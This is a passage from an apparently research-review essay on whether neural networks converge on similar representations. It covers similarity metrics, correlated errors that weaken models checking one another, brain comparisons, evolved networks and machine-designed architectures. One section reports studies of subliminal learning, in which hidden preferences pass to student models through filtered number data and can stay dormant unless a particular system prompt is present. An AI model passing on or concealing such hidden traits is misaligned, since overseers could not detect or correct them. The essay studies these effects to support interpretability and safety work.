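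They then divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. However, in a separate comparison by depth, they found a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how the layers are grouped. The point where a probe can first predict success also may not be where the model's answer is determined.

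The last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on another model, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% on the larger set that at least ten models solved.

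This is limited evidence because the probe detects information about whether an answer will be correct, and the model may not use that information to choose the answer. Similarly, a pupil's nervousness might predict a wrong answer in an exam, but calming the pupil would not supply the right one. The experiment shows that one shared signal has little causal effect, but it doesn't establish whether the rest of the shared representation affects behaviour.

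### Why untrained models look more alike

Across all 800 problems, Usama and Chang found a higher average CKA among models with random weights (0.864) than among trained versions of the same models (0.612), which complicates any claim of convergence based on raw scores. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435).

Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so something else must make them similar. Some of the similarity may come from the prompts, as with the image classifiers whose weights Cui and colleagues scrambled. Some may be due to chance, because Usama and Chang report raw CKA and these models' layers have more units than there are inputs. The small number of inputs may also help explain why trained models scored above 0.8 on subsets of about 200 problems but only 0.612 on all 800.

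A CKA of 0.612 between trained models is therefore not evidence that training made them alike. Usama and Chang go further and argue that training drives models apart. The total score does fall with training, but it does not show where the similarity comes from. It could also fall if training replaced similarity inherited from the prompts with a smaller amount of learned similarity. To separate the two, researchers would have to remove the similarity that the inputs explain, as Cui and colleagues did for images. The baseline also does not show whether similarity grows with capability among trained models.

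### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Researchers can also compare behaviour directly, but here too they need a baseline. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree if they made errors independently. If each is 90% accurate, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%.

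| | Two strong models | Two weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 85% | 48% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 28% |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 76% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 52% |
| Error consistency | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The strong models agree more often, but the weak ones have more in common once accuracy is taken into account.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with CAPA, a measure that counts agreement only when the answers are the same and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose the questions in the table have four options, the models are fully confident, and the strong pair choose the same wrong answer on 3% of questions and different wrong answers on 2%. Observed agreement falls to 88%.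 Independent models would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, and would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%, so expected agreement is about 81.3%. CAPA is then about 0.36.

### Better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary check suggested that changing the architecture, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

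Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

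On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often. Accuracy had a separate effect in the researchers' regression. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on HELM.

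Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models with nothing else in common will choose it. *Great Models Think Alike* assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so it would count these shared errors as similarity. Some answer keys are also wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong", and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Accurate models make few real errors, so such questions could account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

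In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) account for tempting wrong options by using the other models to estimate how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer on each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more failures than expected from these estimates.

Models are less useful for checking one another when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

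Some high correlations between errors are less informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If one forecaster always said 50% and another always said 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because the same outcomes are subtracted from both sets of forecasts.

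None of these studies measured the models' representations, so they can't show that shared representations cause the shared errors. Their results do support a rough prediction that a new model with high scores on standard tests will probably share many of its remaining errors with other accurate models, whoever built it.

### Using similarity to predict behaviour

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured both representational similarity and behaviour. They used CKA to compare the representations of 23 language models, and had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play cooperative games and do creative tasks. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. Their regression predicts about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the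 least similar. More similar pairs also wrote less varied stories and poems.

The link remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for model size, shared tokenizers, shared family, and whether the two models were identical. It was strongest for CKA between early layers, so it may reflect similar representations of words more than similar reasoning. In a number-guessing game with one best strategy, CKA no longer predicted the scores once the researchers accounted for how close the two models' choices were. The lowest CKA of any pair (0.106) was between two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, so low CKA does not mean that models have different origins.

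Similar outputs may be a poor guide to whether two models fail together. Tieman and Markou compared the meaning of models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and found that similarity barely predicted which pairs failed together on benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference in meaning and shared failure was −0.02 after controlling for capability. A measure based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts predicted shared failure somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.15.

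### A preference passed on through numbers

Models can also differ in how they respond to the same training, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, but in their experiments this happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

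Their theory explains why a shared starting point would help. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the base model whose weights have changed by a small amount d. Its outputs on the number prompts change by about Jd, where J is a matrix of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that starts from the same base model and learns to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, first changes its weights by

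ηJᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from other weights, its own matrix replaces the first J and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers teachers made by a small change in weights, whereas many experiments only give the teacher an instruction.

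Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for it than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
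| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architecture) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The starting weights mattered less in OLMo, another family of language models. The median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model, 2.1 when they had the same starting weights but different training text, and 3.4 when they had the same text but different weights. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities can include the teacher's preference for animal words, so the signal is less hidden.

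Researchers also disagree about which training settings matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this claim by tuning the step size for each set-up. With about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the smallest LoRA addition made the student name cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained. Full training also passed on the preference but needed far more data.

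These results count against the idea that general similarity predicts behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that features in two Pythia models with different seeds matched almost as well as features from two dictionaries for the same model. But Tang and colleagues found that the median gain from number lists was at least 18 times as large within one Pythia model as between models with different starting weights. They also found that swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much of a preference passed between them. CKA and neighbour overlap can't capture this difference because they are the same in both directions.

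A likely explanation is that transfer depends on details specific to each model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's preference as a steering vector that the student learns to reproduce. Adding such a vector to a model improved its predictions of number lists most reliably when the vector and the lists came from the same model. Two models can both have a direction for "owl" but differ in how it affects their choice of numbers.

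### Ordinary requests and rare ones

Most of this evidence concerns questions that are common in tests and training data, whereas safety often depends on unusual requests. Suppose two models respond identically to 9,999 of every 10,000 requests and differently to the remaining one, which asks for help with a weapon. They agree on 99.99% of requests, and an average similarity score could be almost as high.

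Models can agree almost completely on everyday questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models responded to 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. But the correlation between models and human participants was also 0.99, so the measure may be too coarse to detect differences that matter. The values that models declared in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices.

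Differences in behaviour are easier to see in scenarios written to force a choice between competing values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tested refused more often on sensitive topics, but in different ways. OpenAI's o3 gave direct refusals significantly more often than the others, while Claude models tended to explain their refusals.

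Models also differ in how they represent moral categories. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared how 23 models represent virtues and the opposing vices. Only gpt-oss-120b and a variant of it represented the two as opposing directions in all five areas of morality tested. For care and harm, the two representations overlapped in 18 of the 23 models. These three studies used different sets of models and tests, so they can't show whether models with similar moral representations also refuse the same requests.

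A model may show a hidden trait only in a particular context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default instructions at the start of every prompt. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when those instructions were present, but in 12.9% when they were absent, close to the 8.9% before training. Models that rely on different cues, as the stitched networks did, can also behave alike when those cues occur together, as they normally do, and then diverge when the cues conflict.

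Researchers therefore have to test a new model on the rare requests. If it behaves like a familiar model on every one of 300 randomly chosen requests of one kind, they can be about 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than 1% of such requests. This result doesn't show how the model will behave on other kinds of request or after further training.

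## Brains, evolved networks and machine-designed architectures

The networks compared so far have much the same origin. People designed them, nearly all learned by gradient descent, and most consist of a few standard parts. Their similarities could therefore come from their designers' habits instead of their tasks or data. Systems with a different origin can help separate these explanations.

### What the designers have in common

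Huh and colleagues raise this problem themselves, citing researchers' shared aim of human-like reasoning and what Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery", in which a design succeeds partly because it suits the available chips. An automated search could avoid the first influence if its scoring did not reward human-like behaviour, but it would usually run on the same chips.

Their argument also applies only to systems that must perform well on many tasks. The representations in a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with the representations in one that keeps a car in its lane. Huh and colleagues expect the shortcuts used by such narrow systems to matter more if energy or computing power limits the progress of general ones. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world and expensive,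 slow hardware limits how much data they can collect.

Even models trained for the same subject, such as materials, can form different representations. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared four materials models on crystals. CKA between the final layers of MACE and CHGNet was above 0.8. Both pass information between neighbouring atoms, and they had similar objectives and overlapping training data. CKA between the transformer-based ORB v2 and each of the others was below 0.4. Even so, a linear decoder could read some properties about equally well from ORB v2 and MACE.

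### Comparing networks with brains

No engineer designed the brain, so a resemblance between brains and networks is harder to attribute to shared design. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They divided each brain's surface into 360 regions and measured how much each region's response differed between every pair of photographs. They then used RSA to compare these differences across people and with the corresponding differences in 37 pretrained models. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions.

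Vision models best matched the brain regions that were most alike across people. Agreement between people predicted how well the models matched each region, with a fitted curve explaining 94% of the variation between regions (R² = 0.94). This figure does not measure how similar the models were to the brain. Differences in scanner signal quality may explain some of the fit, because regions with more reliable signals also agreed more across people. The models also matched the brain's order of processing, with early visual areas most similar to the models' shallowest layers and a region at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals most similar to the deepest.

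Language models matched the brain in fewer places. Their similarity was concentrated in that side region, where it exceeded the vision models', and was near zero or negative in early visual areas and in regions that respond to a scene's layout. The similarity was already present in the models' first layer, and the first-layer score almost fully predicted its later level (a correlation of 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the match may depend mostly on which things a caption mentions, not on how the model combines them.

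The platonic hypothesis predicts that better models should be more like brains. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models became more similar to each other and to the human visual cortex as their performance improved.

The evidence on language models is less consistent. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This resembles the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models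 trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis, which seems generous given these two results.

Brains and artificial networks are also not fully independent cases. People took the photographs and wrote the captions that networks are trained on, and developers keep the designs that do well on tasks people care about. The resemblance between brains and networks makes it unlikely that shared engineering explains all the similarity between networks, but brains have more in common with those networks than an arbitrary learning system would.

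### Would a similarity score reveal a different design?

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether a high similarity score between a brain and a network is evidence that they work in the same way. They replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew, then checked whether standard scores could pick out that architecture from six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches without convolution or attention.

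One score measured how well a linear regression on the candidate's activations predicted the target's units. It usually favoured the correct architecture but failed at several layers. Some layers of ResNet18, for example, looked most like CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, although some others scored nearly as high.

Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score singles out the right architecture with an identifiability index:

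index = (s_right − s_wrong) / (s_right + s_wrong).

Here s_right is the score of the correct architecture and s_wrong is the average score of the others. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the index is 0.14. The index was higher for deeper layers, and higher for realistic images than for textures and noise.

These conditions were unusually favourable because the data had no noise and the candidates included the target's architecture. In a harder test, Han and colleagues excluded that architecture and asked only whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared three targets with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers. At many layers, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

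| Target network | Layers compared | No significant difference in CKA | No significant difference in regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolution) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolution) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (attention) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

The scores of individual models overlapped at almost all layers, so the answer could depend on which models a researcher happened to include.

Recordings from macaques were even less informative. Very different architectures predicted the neurons almost equally well, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. AlexNet predicted the neurons about as well as it predicted the units of another AlexNet. A high similarity score between a machine-designed network and a familiar one would therefore not show that the two compute in the same way.

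### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evolved networks allow a sharper comparison, because researchers can train another network to copy their outputs almost exactly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Behind each picture was a small network that computed the colour of every pixel from its position:

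(h, s, v) = f(x, y, d),

where x and y are the pixel's coordinates, d is its distance from the centre, and h, s and v are hue, saturation and brightness. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' weights and wiring to produce the next 15. Users had no set target and could follow whatever looked interesting.

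Kumar and colleagues took a network that generates a picture of a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

Each hidden unit in these networks has one activation per pixel, so its activations can be viewed as an image. In the evolved network, these images became symmetrical early and stayed that way, and different units showed the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while in the other network it produced meaningless distortions.

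Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. The function y = |x| shows what it means to be unified. One network might compute it as

y = k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)),

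and another as

y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x).

When k, a and b are all 1, the outputs are the same. Increasing k makes both sides steeper, while increasing a changes only the right-hand side.

Kumar and colleagues still found a difference between the networks when they looked at principal components and at changes along random directions in weight space. This suggests that the apparent disorder is not just the result of a rotation hiding tidy features.

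The evidence comes from only three pictures, and each network had to learn only one. The multitask argument, however, predicts convergence among networks that have to do many things. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the platonic hypothesis, although it clearly shows that networks with identical outputs can have different internal representations.

It is also unclear what made the evolved networks tidier. People influenced these networks by selecting the pictures, and may have favoured symmetry. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures, and the results were less varied than those bred by people. People's choices therefore seem to have shaped the pictures, but comparing only the pictures does not show whether those choices also made the networks tidier. In earlier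 work, NEAT networks evolved towards a fixed target picture had more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the lack of a target mattered more than the use of evolution.

Their case that large language models have the same problem is more speculative. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but correct answers do not show whether the mechanisms merged.

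### Tidier solutions from gradient descent

Later work suggests that gradient descent can find more regular representations under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and trained new weights with Adam, and some of the resulting features were symmetrical. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer.

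Do and colleagues measured the share of weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. This share was 0 in networks pruned to the same number of weights by three other methods, so it mattered which connections remained. The best depth differed from picture to picture, and the share fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for activations that were easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. When the method was combined with weight decay, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 typically reached 99% accuracy on new problems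 in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone.

Some networks may not need this help. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences with several independent parts, and the transformers learned factored representations rather than a joint representation of all the parts. In one case, a factored representation would vary in only 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for a joint one.

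Networks that produce the same outputs from different representations can respond differently to the same further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks on one part of their inputs, switching repeatedly between a variation of the original pattern and the original itself. Networks with unified representations preserved the rest of the pattern much better, as long as the variation suited their structure. Training new networks to copy the unified representations also reduced forgetting.

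### What automated design has produced

In conventional neural architecture search, people define a set of possible designs and a program looks for the best one. The result may combine familiar parts in a new way, but it cannot include a part that none of those designs contain. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the starting architecture and the set of variations around it, and a conventional search then looks for the best variation.

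*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) searches for architectures without a starting architecture or a predefined set of possible designs. One language-model agent proposes a design and another writes the code. The system trains each design briefly and adds it to a family tree. To choose which branch to extend, it averages only the best results among a design's descendants, so a few failures do not rule out a promising branch.

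The agents choose the layers, the connections and the loss function, while people still fix the data, the inputs and outputs, and the training procedure. The final designs misclassified 2.05% of images in CIFAR-10 and 15.09% in CIFAR-100, fewer than the designs from the other search methods in the comparison. Although the agents are not limited to a fixed set of options, their designs can still reflect human ideas, because the language models that propose them learned from human writing and code.

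In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe an agent that spent about ten weeks and 100 experiments improving a vision transformer whose attention had to compare channels (separate feature maps) instead of places in the image. A single early idea produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, and the agent mostly proposed small changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to their workflow, which kept a change only if it immediately improved the result, and partly to the agent's reliance on familiar papers. The agent rediscovered several known results and overturned one standard design choice in the unfamiliar setting of channel attention.

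Searches for learning rules have produced familiar results too. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small networks trained by backpropagation. Lion, an optimiser found by automated search at Google in 2023, updates each weight using only the sign of an average of recent gradients. It differs from Adam but still uses backpropagation to compute the gradients.

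### A missing comparison

There seems to be no published study of whether machine-designed networks represent inputs in the same way as human-designed ones. The closest work compares machine-designed networks with one another. *FlowGenesis* (2026), for example, uses CKA to compare self-organised networks that began with different random seeds or numbers of units.

*Weight-Entanglement Meets Gradient-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2023) compares networks that have the same architecture but different weights. Candidate architectures in a search can share one large set of weights, and the selected architecture inherits its part of that set. For one search method, the CKA between a network with inherited weights and the same architecture trained from scratch was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the inherited weights raised these scores to 0.57 and 0.65. A search can therefore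 affect a network's representations through the weights it passes on as well as the architecture it selects.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap for image classifiers. Researchers could take designs from a system such as EvoTreeNAD and human designs from several families, all with similar accuracy. They would train each design from several random starts, with the same data, objective and optimiser, and compute

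gap = S_HH − S_HM.

S_HH is the average similarity between human designs from different families, and S_HM is the average similarity between a human design and a machine design. If S_HH were 0.40 and S_HM were 0.39, machine designs would differ from human designs about as much as human families differ from one another. An S_HM of 0.15 would instead mean that machine design had made a large difference. Runs of the same design from different random starts would give a realistic upper limit for the scores, and untrained copies would show how much similarity comes from the inputs and architectures alone. The researchers should choose the layers in advance and correct the scores for chance. Natural photographs would probably reveal differences best, given the results of Han and colleagues.

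The next step would be to move probes and steering vectors between the two groups and compare the networks' behaviour on rare inputs. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with machine-chosen objectives and learning rules, or with a search that rewards unusual designs. EfficientNet would be an easy place to start because it is a widely available image classifier whose basic architecture came from an automated search in 2019. But people designed the building blocks for that search, so a small difference between EfficientNet and human-designed networks would be weak evidence about searches less constrained by human design.

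### The inference in five premises

Until someone runs such an experiment, the expectation that findings about human-designed networks will carry over to machine-designed ones depends on an argument like this:

1. Capable networks that people designed have similar representations.
2. This similarity comes mainly from their tasks and data, not from their shared design.
3. Machine-designed networks will learn similar tasks from similar data.
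4. Machine design and training will not lead to very different solutions to those tasks.
5. The networks will share the parts of their representations that interpretability tools and predictions of behaviour depend on.

The evidence that capable human-designed networks have similar representations (premise 1) is good for which items are broadly near each other, and weaker for the exact distances between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a related distinction between weak universality, in which networks use the same algorithms but encode them differently, and strong universality, in which the representations converge. It considers the strong form less well supported.

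The best evidence that tasks and data cause the similarity (premise 2) is that models also resemble brains, and that vision models resemble language models with which they share no training data. However, *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, and attributed part of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture. Most surveys cannot separate the effects of data and architecture because the models they compare share both.

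Premise 3 fits current searches, in which people choose the task and the data. It becomes less certain as machines make more of these choices. The agents in EvoTreeNAD can write their own loss functions, and Yu and colleagues describe an earlier system, Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward programs for reinforcement learning. A search could also produce a specialist for a narrow task, which the platonic hypothesis does not cover.

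Evidence on whether machine design leads to different solutions (premise 4) is mixed. In modular addition experiments by Sager and colleagues, every learning rule that generalised produced the same algorithm, although the rules spread it over different numbers of neurons. The skull networks had the same architecture and outputs but very different features, apparently because they reached their solutions in different ways.

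Automated searches may also stay close to known designs. When Safdar and Saadeldin asked their agent for bold structural ideas and listed five example directions, it tried versions of all five. Useful components may also recur regardless of who designs the network. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts 14 architectural traits, including attention and gating, that research groups invented independently at least three times each. But those groups had similar aims and hardware, so a freer search might not find the same traits.

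If machine designs stay close to human ones, findings could carry over even if premise 2 is false and the similarity comes from shared design. This reason for confidence would be less likely to last, because researchers are trying to make searches explore less familiar designs. Safdar and Saadeldin, for instance, propose reserving part of the budget for bold ideas and developing several designs in parallel.

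Whether networks share the parts that matter (premise 5) depends on the intended use. Probes and steering vectors often work after researchers move them between models, which suggests that many useful directions have counterparts in other models. Circuits transfer less directly, and the skull networks show that even a complete match in outputs does not reveal what changing a weight will do. A probe for a broad category could therefore transfer from a human-designed network to a machine-designed one even if a circuit diagram did not.
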